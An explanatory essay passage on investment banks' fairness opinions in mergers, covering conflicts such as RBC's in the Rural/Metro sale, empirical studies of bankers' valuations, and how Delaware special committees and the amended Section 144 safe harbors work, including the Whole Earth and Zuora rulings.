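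The second case went to trial. In late 2010, a special committee at the ambulance company Rural/Metro hired RBC Capital Markets to explore a sale. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015), RBC did not tell the full board that it planned to use its position at Rural/Metro to win lending work from bidders for Emergency Medical Services, a larger ambulance company that was for sale at the same time. Nor did it tell them that it was seeking lending work from Warburg Pincus, which was bidding for Rural/Metro. RBC's bankers also lowered their valuation of Rural/Metro, which made Warburg's offer look better. The directors first saw the valuation late on the evening they approved the sale at $17.25 a share.

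The court unanimously held RBC liable for aiding and abetting the directors' breach of their duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court upheld an award of more than $75 million against the bank, or 83% of the roughly $91 million that shareholders had lost. The directors had been careless, but the waivers that shield Delaware directors from damages for carelessness do not protect their bankers.

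The ruling is narrower than the size of the award suggests, because RBC lost for knowingly misleading the board. The Supreme Court declined to adopt the trial judge's description of financial advisers as "gatekeepers" and noted that their duties come mainly from their contracts with clients. A bank that disclosed its interests and then approved a poor price within a defensible range would face little risk of liability under this precedent. Two lawsuits also cannot show how often conflicts change an opinion, which requires statistics on many deals.

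### Disclosure as a remedy

Barclays and RBC both kept conflicts from their clients, and regulators have mostly responded to conflicts by requiring banks and companies to disclose them. FINRA's rule 5150, in force since late 2007, covers conflicts and internal reviews. A bank that knows its opinion will reach public shareholders must disclose whether any fee for the opinion or for advice, or any other significant payment it will receive, depends on the deal closing. It must also disclose any material paid relationships with the parties from the past two years or agreed for the future.

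Berger and colleagues point out that the bank reports its conflicts to the board, but the company prepares the filing that shareholders read, so managers could cut or soften the disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those filings, requires conflict disclosures, including amounts, in mergers that need a shareholder vote. It does not require them in cash tender offers, in which the buyer buys shares directly from shareholders.

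This difference let Berger and colleagues compare deals under no regulator, one regulator and both. They scored conflict disclosures from 0 to 1 in 741 deals announced between 2000 and 2015, giving more credit for specific statements than for vague ones. Before FINRA's rule, mergers scored 0.075 higher than tender offers, a gap equal to about 12% of the average score. After the rule, tender offers' scores rose by 0.36, and the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that each regulator helps when it acts alone, but that adding FINRA made merger disclosures worse, perhaps because the SEC left some of the work to FINRA. They found a larger effect in months when the SEC had many filings to review.

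The evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The gap could have closed because tender offer disclosures improved, not because merger disclosures got worse, and the large rise for tender offers makes this plausible. It is hard to credit that rise entirely to FINRA, since its rule covered every deal at once and other things changed over the same years. Berger and colleagues also report that adding FINRA reduced how often companies disclosed anything, but more than 99% of the deals had some disclosure, so this result depends on the seven that had none.

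Their scores also rely on the disclosures being true. A detailed but misleading statement, like the one Del Monte's shareholders first received, could have scored well. Enforcement was also light. Berger and colleagues cite a study by Tuch, which found that FINRA censured no investment bankers over a merger from January 2008 to June 2013, even though the Del Monte ruling came during that period.

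Shareholders can sue for more information before they vote. In June 2026 Fox agreed to buy the streaming company Roku for about $22 billion. Morgan Stanley was one of Fox's financial advisers, and its lending arm had committed $12 billion in short-term financing for the purchase (S&P Global, 2026). In September a Fox shareholder sued the company and its board. According to Law360's *Fox Investor Sues Over Morgan Stanley Role In $22B Deal*, the suit asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to block the vote until investors learned more about Morgan Stanley's alleged conflicts.

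The suit did not stop the deal. Shareholders of both companies approved it on 14 October, according to preliminary counts reported in *Fox's $22 Billion Roku Acquisition Secures Shareholder Approval* (Manfredi, 2026). Fox completed the purchase on 6 November. *FOX closes Roku acquisition* (secwatch.observer, 2026) lists $10.4 billion in loans for the purchase, with Morgan Stanley as the lenders' agent.

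More disclosure would have done little to help many of these investors. Quartr's *Roku (ROKU) Proxy filing summary* (2026) shows that only Class B shareholders could vote on Fox's side, even though Fox was paying for Roku partly with new Class A shares. Holders of 38.76% of the Class B shares had already agreed to support the deal. On Roku's side, holders of 54.8% of the voting power had committed to support it, so the other shareholders could not have changed the result.

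Disclosing a conflict is of limited help even to a shareholder whose vote counts. Suppose she was 70% confident that a deal was fair, and the bank's approval raised that to 80%. She then reads that the bank will earn $43 million if the deal closes, and decides that it would have approved almost anything. She should go back to about 70%, because she now has reason to ignore the opinion but has learned nothing new about the price. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the shareholder knows the adviser's exact bias, and the adviser still cannot tell her much. She can vote no, sell her shares or sue, but she can't order another valuation. Since contingent fees are so common, learning of one barely helps her tell good deals from bad.

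A board that learns of a conflict early can still hire a different bank, forbid its adviser to lend to bidders, or have someone else contact rival buyers. Del Monte's directors could have done all of this if Barclays had told them about its dealings with KKR and Vestar at the time. The company sent its shareholders a fuller account on 4 February 2011, after the board had signed the merger agreement and Barclays had finished looking for other buyers.

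## What studies of fairness opinions have found

Researchers have studied the filings of hundreds or thousands of deals to see whether conflicts like those at Del Monte and Rural/Metro affect fairness opinions in general. They can't check a bank's valuation against a known correct price, so they use indirect tests, such as how share prices react to an opinion or whether bankers' assumptions vary with the price their client has agreed to.

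### Deals with and without an opinion

The simplest test compares deals with an opinion to deals without one. *Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) did this for mergers from 1994 to 2003, when most targets but only 37% of buyers obtained opinions. Targets' opinions made no difference to the outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid lower premiums, and lower still if several advisers had given one. Yet their shares earned 2.3% less around the announcement than other buyers' shares did, a difference of $230 million for a buyer worth $10 billion. The gap was larger when the premium was high.

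Investors may mark down buyers that get fairness opinions, even when those buyers pay less, because they dislike the deals themselves. Buyers, unlike targets, often do without an opinion, and a board may be more likely to get one when it expects shareholders to dislike the deal. Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, found signs that boards want opinions for legal cover. They also found that shareholders on both sides discounted deals with opinions, though less so when the adviser had a good reputation.

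According to Liu's *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015), the early studies of targets, including Makhija and Narayanan's, relied mainly on a commercial database that often failed to record targets' opinions correctly. If many of the targets listed without an opinion actually had one, comparing them with the other targets reveals little.

Liu collected data by hand on 2,768 deals from 1996 to 2011 and looked for buyers that got a fairness opinion for a reason unrelated to the quality of the deal. The main American stock exchanges require a buyer's shareholders to vote if it pays for a merger by issuing new shares equal to about 20% or more of its existing ones. A buyer with 100 million shares would need a vote to issue 20.1 million more but not to issue 19.9 million, though the two deals are otherwise similar. Liu found that buyers just above the threshold were much more likely to get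 an opinion than those just below it. Their shares also did better when the deal was announced, as did the combined shares of the two merging companies.

But crossing the line brings a shareholder vote as well as an opinion. Managers who face a vote may choose better deals, and investors may welcome the vote, so the opinion may account for none of the difference. Managers who fear a vote can also stay just below the line by issuing 19.9 million shares. Liu found that companies on either side of the line had similar characteristics, which makes such avoidance less of a concern but doesn't separate the effect of the vote from that of the opinion.

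Liu also studied targets that, like Del Monte, obtained more than one opinion. Their share rose from 7% early in the period to 25% later. These targets were more often large, or the subject of a management buyout, in which a company's own managers take part in buying it. After a statistical correction for such differences, Liu estimated that extra opinions raised target shareholders' returns by 31% over the 41 trading days around the announcement. That estimate is too large to take literally. *The Cost of Equity* (Eaton, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a median premium of about 36% across 899 deals, so an extra opinion would account for most of the premium in a typical deal. Liu's correction probably missed some of the differences between deals with more than one opinion and other deals.

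So the early finding that fairness opinions are associated with worse deals for buyers is weak evidence that the opinions cause harm. Liu's results are not much stronger evidence that they help.

### What the valuations add to the share price

An opinion that leaves the deal unchanged can still contain useful information. In *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, Cain and Denis (2010) studied valuations of merger targets from 1998 to 2005. They found that buyers' banks were more optimistic than targets' banks, and leading banks were more accurate than less prominent ones. In Cain's dissertation covering the same years, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, buyers' banks valued targets well above the offer price, while targets' banks were right on average.

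Cain later described the targets' banks less favourably. In *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012), a university press release about a sample of more than 500 valuations, he said that these banks were too pessimistic by some measures. Overvaluing the target makes the price look like a bargain to the buyer, and undervaluing it makes the price look good to the target, so either error helps the deal go through.

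Cain tested whether the valuations contained anything new by looking at buyers' share prices around the date of the proxy statement, when investors could read the bank's valuation but already knew the offer price. Buyers' shares did better when the target's bank had valued the target further above the offer price, as if investors had just learned that the buyer was underpaying. But the proxy statement often also contains the managers' forecasts, so investors may have been learning from those and not from the bankers' judgment.

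Cain compared the valuations to stock analysts' recommendations, which tend to be too favourable but still help investors choose between shares. If a bank always values companies 10% too low, readers can correct for that, and a company it values at $60 is still worth more than one it values at $50. This works only if the bias is about the same in every deal. If bankers lower their valuations more when the price is poor, readers will correct too little in the deals where they most need to.

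Shaffer checked valuations against the targets' later share prices. This is normally impossible, because the buyer absorbs the target. But a few of the 2006–2016 deals he studied collapsed unexpectedly after shareholders had received the valuations, and the targets stayed independent. Regulators were the usual cause.

Suppose two companies both trade at $40 and both accept $50, but one's bank values it at $48 and the other's at $55. Regulators then block both deals. If the valuations were uninformative, neither company should do better than the other. Shaffer found that targets with higher valuations had higher returns over the medium to long term, after allowing for the lost premium. The banks may have had private information, or careful valuation may sometimes detect that the market has mispriced a share. The sample was small, but this is better evidence than the proxy-date test because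 Shaffer compared the valuations with later returns instead of investors' first reactions.

For deals that closed, Shaffer used the performance of the buyer's shares to estimate what the target was worth to the buyer. On average, the bank's valuation predicted this better than the target's share price before the deal did. This is an easy test to pass, as he partly acknowledges, because a bank's valuation sometimes includes the gains from combining the companies. The offer price may include them too, and the bankers knew the offer price.

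Shaffer's collapsed deals support Davidoff's view that the board book is more useful than the letter. Both banks in the example above could have written that $50 was fair. A director would have learned nothing from those letters about which company to hold on to, but comparing the valuations would have provided a useful, if unreliable, hint.

### Fitting the valuation to the price

Shaffer also tested whether bankers adjust their valuations to justify the price. He argues that no outsider can measure a target's true value well enough to show that a bank's figure is wrong, so he looked at discount rates. Finance theory and industry custom roughly indicate which rate suits a company. A bank can make a low price look fair by using a higher rate.

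He found that when the agreed premium was five percentage points lower, bankers' discount rates were on average 0.1 percentage points higher than expected. For the invented company in the valuation example, raising the rate from 9% to 9.1% cuts the value from $16.54 a share to $16.29, or about 1.5%. Shaffer found a similar sensitivity in his sample. If a share trades at $100 and the agreed price is $125 instead of $130, the valuation falls by about $1.50, so bankers offset about 30% of the $5 difference by changing this one assumption.

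The link could also run the other way, because a bank that sincerely considers a company risky will use a high rate and may advise its client to accept a lower price. The published version of the research, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* (Shaffer, 2024), distinguishes such honest disagreements from attempts to please managers, and still finds the latter. The 30% figure is also an average, so it could reflect slight bias among all bankers or strong bias among a minority. The pattern weakened in later years, especially at investment banks. Shaffer thinks this is because a Delaware judge criticised Goldman Sachs's work in the *Southern Peru* case.

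A bank can also adjust its growth rates, its forecasts or its choice of comparable companies, so the total amount of fitting could be larger. But some evidence on comparable companies points the other way. Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Peer selection and valuation in mergers and acquisitions*, found that banks strategically chose large, fast-growing companies with high multiples, and that these features were associated with higher premiums. Such comparisons help a seller demand more money but make the final offer look less generous, so a target's bank that cared only about getting the deal approved would avoid them.

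### Fees and clients

If contingent fees distort opinions, banks that earn them should value targets lower than banks on flat fees do. Eaton, Guo, Liu and Tu tested this in their study of the cost of equity, the yearly return shareholders require. For a company without debt, this is the discount rate in a DCF valuation. They drew 1,000 deals at random from 4,337 announced between 1993 and 2017, and found enough information on 899. Banks with contingent fees wrote 83% of the opinions.

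After allowing for the target's size, risk and other characteristics, Eaton and colleagues found that those banks used slightly lower rates, though the difference was usually small enough to be chance. In 29 deals, the target had hired one bank on a contingent fee and another on a flat fee. The average rate was 13.19% for the contingent-fee banks and 13.31% for the flat-fee banks, but the contingent-fee banks had the higher median, at 13.33% compared with 12.5%.

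Twenty-nine deals may be too few to detect a modest bias, such as an extra half a percentage point on the discount rate, which would lower the invented company's value by about 7%. Still, the result agrees with earlier work. Cain and Denis found that accuracy did not depend on the fee structure, and Makhija and Narayanan found that investors did not seem to care about the fee structure. Eaton and colleagues cite Rau (2000) and Calomiris and Hitscherich (2007) for similar conclusions about advisers' fees in mergers.

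The opinions may still be biased. In Cain's dissertation, buyers' banks overvalued targets regardless of their fees or any earlier work with the companies. A flat fee does not remove the hope of repeat business, and a second bank usually knows what the first one concluded. Nothing in the studies suggests that a rule changing only how companies pay for the opinion would do much.

The client's interests seem to matter more. In management buyouts, the managers who supply the bank's forecasts gain from a low price. Eaton and colleagues found that banks in these deals used discount rates 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points higher than in other deals with similar targets. Adding 4.1 points to the invented company's 9% discount rate would cut its value from $16.54 a share to about $10.09, so an $11 offer would look generous. Management buyouts made up about 2% of the sample, or roughly twenty deals, and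 their targets may have been riskier in ways that weren't measured. But the gap is about 40 times the shift Shaffer found for a premium five points lower, and unmeasured risk would have to be very large to explain all of it.

Across all deals, Eaton and colleagues found no significant link between the rate and the premium. They found that higher rates went with lower premiums when the bank's estimate was more precise, but they describe the results as "not particularly strong".

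### More lawsuits, lower valuations

*Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation* (Yost, 2024) describes research by Yost and three co-authors suggesting that the risk of lawsuits can lead banks to value a company lower, although it ought to make them more reluctant to approve a bad price. A low valuation helps the company's managers in merger disputes because it makes the price look good. In one type of dispute, called appraisal, shareholders who reject a merger price ask a judge to value their shares instead. In 2007, a Delaware court ruling made appraisal less risky for shareholders, and a change in the law guaranteed interest on the award. By 2013–2015, nearly one in three Delaware targets faced an appraisal claim, and other merger lawsuits had become more common too.

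The researchers compared Delaware targets with targets from other states, before and after 2007. To measure how banks chose comparable companies, they worked out every group a bank could have picked from the target's broad industry, then ranked the bank's actual group by its median multiple. For example, a bank that picks three companies out of ten has 120 possible groups. A choice that ranks above only 30 of them is at the 25th percentile, and the bank may be making the target look less valuable.

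After 2007, Delaware targets' percentile fell by 16.2% of the sample average compared with targets elsewhere. The ratio of DCF values to the deal price fell by 5.2%. Valuations rose back to roughly their old level after Delaware courts made merger lawsuits much less attractive in late 2015 and early 2016. The first change alone might have been a coincidence, because the financial crisis began at about the same time, but it would be hard to explain both changes without the lawsuits.

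The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the study, *The Strategic Choice of Peers in M&A Valuations* (Imperatore, Pundrich and colleagues, 2021), covered 663 opinions and reported a 32.8% fall in the value of the chosen companies. The ranking also depends on standard industry codes, which Eaton, Guo, Liu and Officer found poor at identifying the companies that bankers consider similar. This matters less because the researchers were measuring changes over time and the DCF values moved in the same direction.

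Low valuations seem to have helped protect against appraisal claims, which rose by 11.4% among Delaware targets whose banks chose highly valued companies, but by 7% among the others. Shareholders may have received less as a result. Premiums at Delaware targets rose by about 3.1% overall but fell slightly where banks had chosen companies with low values. Yost and his co-authors found more downward bias in management buyouts and going-private deals, and where the chief executive took part in the negotiations and the board had not appointed a special committee.

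Pressure from regulators can also produce more opinions without making them more useful. A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a listed shell company that raises cash from the public and then merges with a private business. In March 2022 the SEC proposed stricter rules for these mergers. The 2023 post *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform* reports that almost two-thirds of the deals announced after the proposal had a fairness opinion, compared with 13% before.

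Many of the opinions assessed whether the target business was worth the stated price, when they should have assessed whether the deal was fair to the SPAC's public shareholders. Suppose a SPAC sells 8 million shares at $10 each and gives its founders another 2 million for almost nothing. It has $80 million in cash, or $8 for each of its 10 million shares. It then issues 10 million new shares to buy a business worth $100 million. The combined company is worth $180 million and has 20 million shares, or $9 each. A bank could truthfully write that the business was worth the 10 million shares paid for it, valued at $10 each, even though the public shareholders had lost $1 on every share. Tuch (2023), in an article also called *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform*, found that, with one exception, the opinions did not include the analysis needed to judge the deal from the public shareholders' position.

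### The refusals that researchers cannot see

Like Duff & Phelps' review, almost all of this research depends on public filings, so it can miss prices that banks privately refused to support. Eaton and colleagues started their cost-of-equity study with 8,232 deals but found usable documents for only 4,337. Some of the other companies had never reached a merger agreement. Others had sold themselves before electronic filing was common, or through tender offers, which did not require them to disclose a valuation. If a bank's refusal ended talks before anyone announced a deal, that deal would not be among the 8,232 either.

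This makes a careful bank look much like a careless one. Suppose two banks each consider 1,000 deals, of which 200 are underpriced. The careful bank refuses to approve 120 of the underpriced deals, which its clients then drop, while the careless bank approves all 1,000. A researcher will find 880 opinions from the careful bank and 1,000 from the careless one, all calling the price fair. Underpriced deals make up 9% of the careful bank's approvals and 20% of the careless bank's, but the researcher can't see this without knowing what each company was really worth. If the buyers had instead raised their offers in those 120 deals, both banks would have 1,000 approvals on file, and the researcher would see no sign of the careful bank's initial refusals.

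The same gap affects the finding by Kisgen and colleagues that targets' opinions don't change outcomes. If buyers offer more because they know the target's bank will have to approve the price, opinions could be raising prices throughout the market, including in deals that never had one. Shaffer's collapsed deals can't settle this, since most of them failed because of regulators. Refusals are occasionally documented. Liu reproduces an opinion that called a deal's initial terms unfair and a later one that called the revised terms fair. This example shows that a refusal can lead to new terms, but not how often it does.

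Most of the evidence is also getting old. *The Role of Boutique Advisers in Fairness Opinions*, a study of smaller specialist advisers published in July 2026, uses deals from 2005 to 2016. Shaffer's sample also ends in 2016, and Yost's in 2018. If banks have become more careful since *Southern Peru*, these samples would show only the beginning of the change.

The research gives directors good reason to read the bank's calculations and to ask why a discount rate is higher than usual, especially if managers are among the buyers. It gives shareholders much less reason to rely on the word "fair". No one has measured how often American banks approve unfair prices. Disagreement is easier to study in Australia, where researchers can observe when an independent expert and the client differ over whether a takeover price is fair, as *The quality of other assurance services supplied by accounting firms*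 explains.

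## How a special committee works and what the law grants for using one

When a controlling shareholder is on the other side of a deal, a special committee usually makes the decision that a fairness opinion leaves open. Delaware law gives companies a legal advantage for using a committee, and the size of that advantage has changed several times since 1994.

### Setting up a committee

The sale of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of plant-based sweeteners, went through all the usual steps, but several were handled badly. In June 2023 Sababa, an investment company run by the entrepreneur Martin Franklin, offered $4 a share for the stock it did not already own. Franklin's son Michael was Whole Earth's chief executive. A shareholder later sued. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the Delaware judge Lori Will (2026) took the facts from the shareholder's complaint, as judges must when defendants ask for early dismissal,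 so these facts remain allegations.

The board first chooses the committee's members. Lawyers typically ask each candidate about jobs, investments, family ties and friendships that connect them to the other side, and the board decides whether any of these could affect the candidate's judgment. Whole Earth's board picked three directors the day after the offer arrived and found that none had a material interest in it. One was Irwin Simon, the executive chairman, who had worked with Martin Franklin since 2002. On the day the board approved the sale, Simon signed a six-month consulting agreement worth $1.4 million with Whole Earth and the buyer. Conflicts like this can arise after the board chooses the members, so careful committees check again before they vote.

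The board also writes a mandate that states what the committee may do. A weak mandate only lets the committee review the controlling shareholder's offer. A strong one lets it bargain, look for other buyers, leave the company as it is, or refuse the offer. The full board should promise not to go ahead without the committee's approval, because in a merger the committee formally only makes a recommendation, which the board could otherwise ignore.

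Committees hire their own lawyers and bankers because the company's regular advisers answer to its managers and may hope for work from the controlling shareholder. Whole Earth's committee chose the investment bank Jefferies, which had just coordinated a $550 million share offering for another of Franklin's companies. Jefferies gave the board a memo about its past work for him but left out a $1.85 billion acquisition on which it was then advising his company.

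Members usually receive a fixed fee so that their pay doesn't depend on the outcome. Whole Earth paid $1,500 a meeting. But at the meeting where it approved the sale, the board also gave the three members bonuses of $100,000 to $130,000. Even if nobody had promised these in advance, a director who expects a bonus for a completed deal has much the same incentive as a banker on a contingent fee.

The committee then looks for other buyers so that it can compare offers and has an alternative if it refuses the first one. Jefferies sent information to eleven possible bidders, including Sababa, and asked seven of the others for indications of interest, but none made one. The other bidders also knew less than Sababa, because Michael Franklin had secretly sent his father's firm a valuation of Whole Earth at $9.73 a share when the stock traded at $3.84, and Jefferies did not give it to them. A search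 works even less well when a majority owner will not sell, because no one else can then buy control.

Sababa raised its offer from $4 to $4.50 a share. The committee refused to support $4.75 and accepted $4.875, which Franklin described as his best and final offer. That was 22% above his first offer and 56% above the share price before his bid. But managers had lowered their forecasts twice during the talks, and Jefferies' DCF valuation, based on the lowered forecasts, still had a midpoint of $7.80. The committee kept minutes for only two of its twenty meetings, and kept none for the meeting at which it accepted the price.

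### Why the power to refuse matters most

Independent members and good advisers are of little use if the controlling shareholder can complete the deal without the committee. Suppose a minority share is worth $20 if nothing changes and $30 to the controlling shareholder. A committee that can refuse will not accept less than $20, and he will not pay more than $30. If they split the difference, the price is $25. More generally,

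$$p=s+k(v-s)$$

where $p$ is the price, $s$ is what a share is worth if the committee refuses, $v$ is what it is worth to the controlling shareholder, and $k$ is the fraction of the gain that the committee wins. Skilled bankers may raise $k$, and a rival bidder raises $s$. A committee that cannot refuse has neither. The controlling shareholder can offer $16 and have the board he chose approve it, whatever the committee recommends.

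He can also threaten to lower the value of the shares if the committee refuses. If he could credibly threaten to reduce it to $14, an equal split would give a price of $22, and the committee would be right to accept anything above $14.

A threat of this kind decided *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994). The French company Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems and wanted the rest. Lynch's committee asked for $17 a share. Alcatel made a final offer of $15.50 and told the committee it was ready to take a lower price straight to shareholders if the committee refused. The committee gave in. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the committee's approval carried little weight in court because it had not been free to refuse.

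Shareholders also learn nothing about a deal's merits from the approval of a committee that could not refuse it. A committee with a real veto still cannot force a controlling shareholder to make a good offer or sell to someone else, and it may bargain badly with the powers it has, as a judge found in *Southern Peru*.

### From *Lynch* to *Match Group*

The court in *Lynch* also required judges to review a merger with a controlling shareholder for entire fairness, Delaware's strictest standard, even if the company had used an effective committee. The judge examines the process (who proposed the deal and when, how the two sides bargained, what they disclosed) and the price, and the defendants must normally prove that both were fair. An effective committee shifted the burden of proof, so the shareholder who sued had to prove unfairness. An informed majority-of-the-minority vote, in which a deal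 passes only if most shares held by minority shareholders favour it, had the same effect.

This benefit was modest because the burden of proof settles a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the judge still had to hear the evidence. Defendants could rarely get even weak suits dismissed early, so those suits were worth bringing. Suppose a trial would cost the defendants $6 million, and the plaintiff has a 2% chance of winning $50 million. The claim has an expected value of $1 million, but the defendants save money by settling for anything below $7 million. Controlling shareholders also had little legal reason to offer both a committee and a vote, since adding the second protection gave them no further legal benefit.

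The Delaware Supreme Court gave controlling shareholders a reason to use both a special committee and a minority shareholder vote in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually called *MFW*. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned about 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest, but only if the committee and holders of a majority of the minority shares both agreed. The committee got the price raised from $24 to $25 a share, and holders of about 65% of the minority shares voted in favour. The court applied the business judgment rule, so it did not second-guess the price.

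To earn this treatment, the controlling shareholder has to accept both conditions at the outset. The committee must be independent, be free to choose its own advisers and to reject the deal definitively, and negotiate the price carefully. The minority's vote must be informed and uncoerced. In *Flood v. Synutra* (2018), the court explained that "at the outset" means before the two sides start bargaining over economic terms. Otherwise a controlling shareholder could trade the minority vote for a lower price, for example by offering to allow the vote if the committee drops its request for another dollar a share.

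Each of the two protections makes up for a weakness in the other. The committee can bargain for the minority shareholders, who number in the thousands and so cannot negotiate themselves, only accept or reject the offer. Their vote is a check on the committee, which may be too friendly with the controlling shareholder, because they have no such friendship.

*Match Group* (2024) extended this approach beyond buyouts. The case concerned the dating company's separation from its controlling shareholder, IAC, and one of the three committee members was IAC's former chief financial officer. The court held that the two-part test applied to every deal that gives a controlling shareholder a benefit the other shareholders do not get, and that every committee member had to be independent. After the ruling, even a company buying a building from its controlling shareholder needed both a fully independent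 committee and a shareholder vote, or it risked a trial over entire fairness.

### What Section 144 requires

Delaware's legislature loosened these rules within a year. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), enacted on 25 March 2025, rewrote Section 144 of the state's corporate law. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many saw it as an effort to win back companies considering a move to other states. Under the bill's safe harbors, if a deal follows set procedures, shareholders who allege a breach of duty cannot have it blocked or collect damages from the directors, officers or controlling shareholder.

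| Type of deal | Approval that protects it |
|---|---|
| With a director or officer | Disinterested directors *or* disinterested shareholders |
| With a controlling shareholder | Committee *or* disinterested shareholders |
| Controlling shareholder takes the company private | Committee *and* disinterested shareholders |

A deal without the right approval is still protected if it is "fair as to the corporation and the corporation's stockholders", which the bill's official summary equates with entire fairness. For deals with a controlling shareholder, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) sets these conditions for the committee:

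- The board has expressly given it authority to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and to reject it.
- It has at least two directors, and the board has determined that each of them is disinterested.
- All its members know the material facts, including the controlling shareholder's interest in the deal.
- A majority of the disinterested directors then serving on it approve the deal or recommend it, "in good faith and without gross negligence".

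A director is disinterested if she is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. (Delaware directors must be natural persons, so an AI system could advise a committee but not sit on it.)

For the shareholder vote, the deal's terms must already require the approval of disinterested shareholders when the company asks them to vote. The vote must be informed and uncoerced, and a majority of the votes they cast must favour the deal.

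Several of these conditions are easier to meet than those in the earlier cases. If a board declares three committee members disinterested and one turns out to have a conflict, the deal can still qualify if the other two approved it, whereas under *Match Group* it would not have qualified. The controlling shareholder can also wait until the bargaining is over before agreeing to a vote. Counting only votes cast also reduces the number of votes needed. If minority shareholders own 60 million shares but vote only 36 million, approval takes just over 18 million votes, or 30% of the minority's shares, instead of the just over 30 million needed for a majority of all their shares.

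Fewer owners also count as controlling shareholders. To qualify, an owner must now have a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least one-third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority owner.

Directors are harder to challenge as well. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's tests of independence, including independence from any controlling shareholder involved, judges must presume that she is disinterested. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut this. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* describes a June 2026 ruling, *Ayers v. Foley*, which applied the presumption beyond the safe harbors. In the Whole Earth case, one director had earned more than $12 million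 working for Simon's former company. Will still treated him as disinterested because the job had ended a decade earlier, and she thought older precedents led to the same result. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) suggests that some of them arguably did not. (Texas goes further and lets companies ask a court to rule on a committee's independence in advance.)

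Shareholders soon challenged the statute itself. In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a shareholder alleged that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority owner for an asset connected to a wind project in Idaho. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, by Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues, describes his two constitutional objections. He argued that the legislature had taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity. He also argued that it had wiped out claims over completed deals, since SB 21 covers past deals unless someone had sued or demanded records by 17 February 2025.

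The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. Judges can still hear these claims and decide whether a deal qualifies, but they cannot grant the usual remedies if it does. According to Richards Layton's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the court noted that older statutes already limited remedies, including the one that lets companies waive directors' liability for carelessness. The court also doubted that shareholders in past deals have a property right to keep the law unchanged.

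### When a committee's approval fails

The Whole Earth ruling, in August 2026, was the first to decide whether a deal qualified for the new safe harbors. Martin Franklin's company owned less than 20% of the shares, and the judge applied the rules for deals with directors and officers. The board knew about the family tie, and most of its members were disinterested. The deal failed at this stage because of how the board handled a leak.

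Michael Franklin had passed confidential information to his father's firm. When the board found out, it asked him to promise in writing to stay out of the sale and stop sharing information. He refused, went on paid leave and in October 2023 resigned as chief executive, but he remained a director. Later that month the company sent him the minutes of the meetings he had missed, and he was present when the committee reported to the board on his father's offer. The company told shareholders in the proxy statement that it had given him no information about the sale process. More than 81% of the eligible votes were cast in favour of the sale.

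Will found it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent and that shareholders had voted on false information, so neither safe harbor applied yet. She still dismissed the claims against every director except Simon and Michael Franklin, because the company's charter waived damages for carelessness and the complaint did not show that the others had acted in bad faith. Directors who fall outside the safe harbor through gross negligence alone may therefore owe no damages.

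### Zuora

A more careful committee won its case on 4 December 2026. Zuora, a subscription-software company, had agreed in October 2024 to sell itself to Silver Lake in a deal that Bloomberg Law's *Silver Lake's $1.7 Billion Zuora Deal Hit With Court Challenge* (2024) valued at $1.7 billion. Zuora's founder and chief executive, Tien Tzuo, held about 37% of the votes but 6.5% of the equity. Silver Lake held $400 million in notes and warrants convertible into shares and had designated one of Zuora's directors.

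InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026) describes how Zuora's committee worked. The board formed it in March 2024, under pressure from activist investors. The committee hired the bank Qatalyst Partners and met 32 times in five months. It approached 14 possible bidders and heard from another 19. Silver Lake and GIC, a sovereign wealth fund, made the highest offer the committee could act on, at $10 a share. In February 2025, holders of 58% of the unaffiliated shares voted for the deal, and it closed the next day.

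The investment firm Meteora Capital sued Tzuo and the director for breach of duty, and Silver Lake for aiding and abetting them. It argued that Tzuo's promise to respect the committee and the vote had been conditional. The judge found that the promise covered every situation in which the *MFW* protections applied. Meteora also questioned the independence of the committee's chair, who had long served on the board with Tzuo and had invested $250,000 in a Silver Lake fund. He had sold that investment before joining the committee, and the judge found that the allegations did not overcome the statutory presumption. The judge also rejected Meteora's complaints about the proxy statement and dismissed the case.

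The most important part of the ruling is its distinction between the statute and *MFW*. Meeting the statute's conditions gives directors and controlling shareholders "remedial immunity", meaning they pay no damages but may still have breached their duties, whereas meeting the *MFW* conditions "extinguishes any breach of duty". The difference mattered to Silver Lake because a party can be liable for aiding and abetting a breach only if there was one.

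SB 21 expressly preserves claims against outsiders who knowingly help directors breach their duties. A buyer or bank could therefore owe damages over a deal even when the directors are immune, much as RBC did in the Rural/Metro case. A controlling shareholder who wants to protect its partners and advisers still has good reason to promise both a committee and a vote before bargaining begins, even though the statute lets it promise the vote later.

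The judge decided that Zuora's process met the legal conditions but did not find that $10 was the best available price. The committee's 32 meetings show only that it spent time on the deal. The search is better evidence about the price, because none of the 33 possible bidders made a higher offer that the committee could accept, although some may have been deterred by Tzuo's voting power.

### R1 RCM

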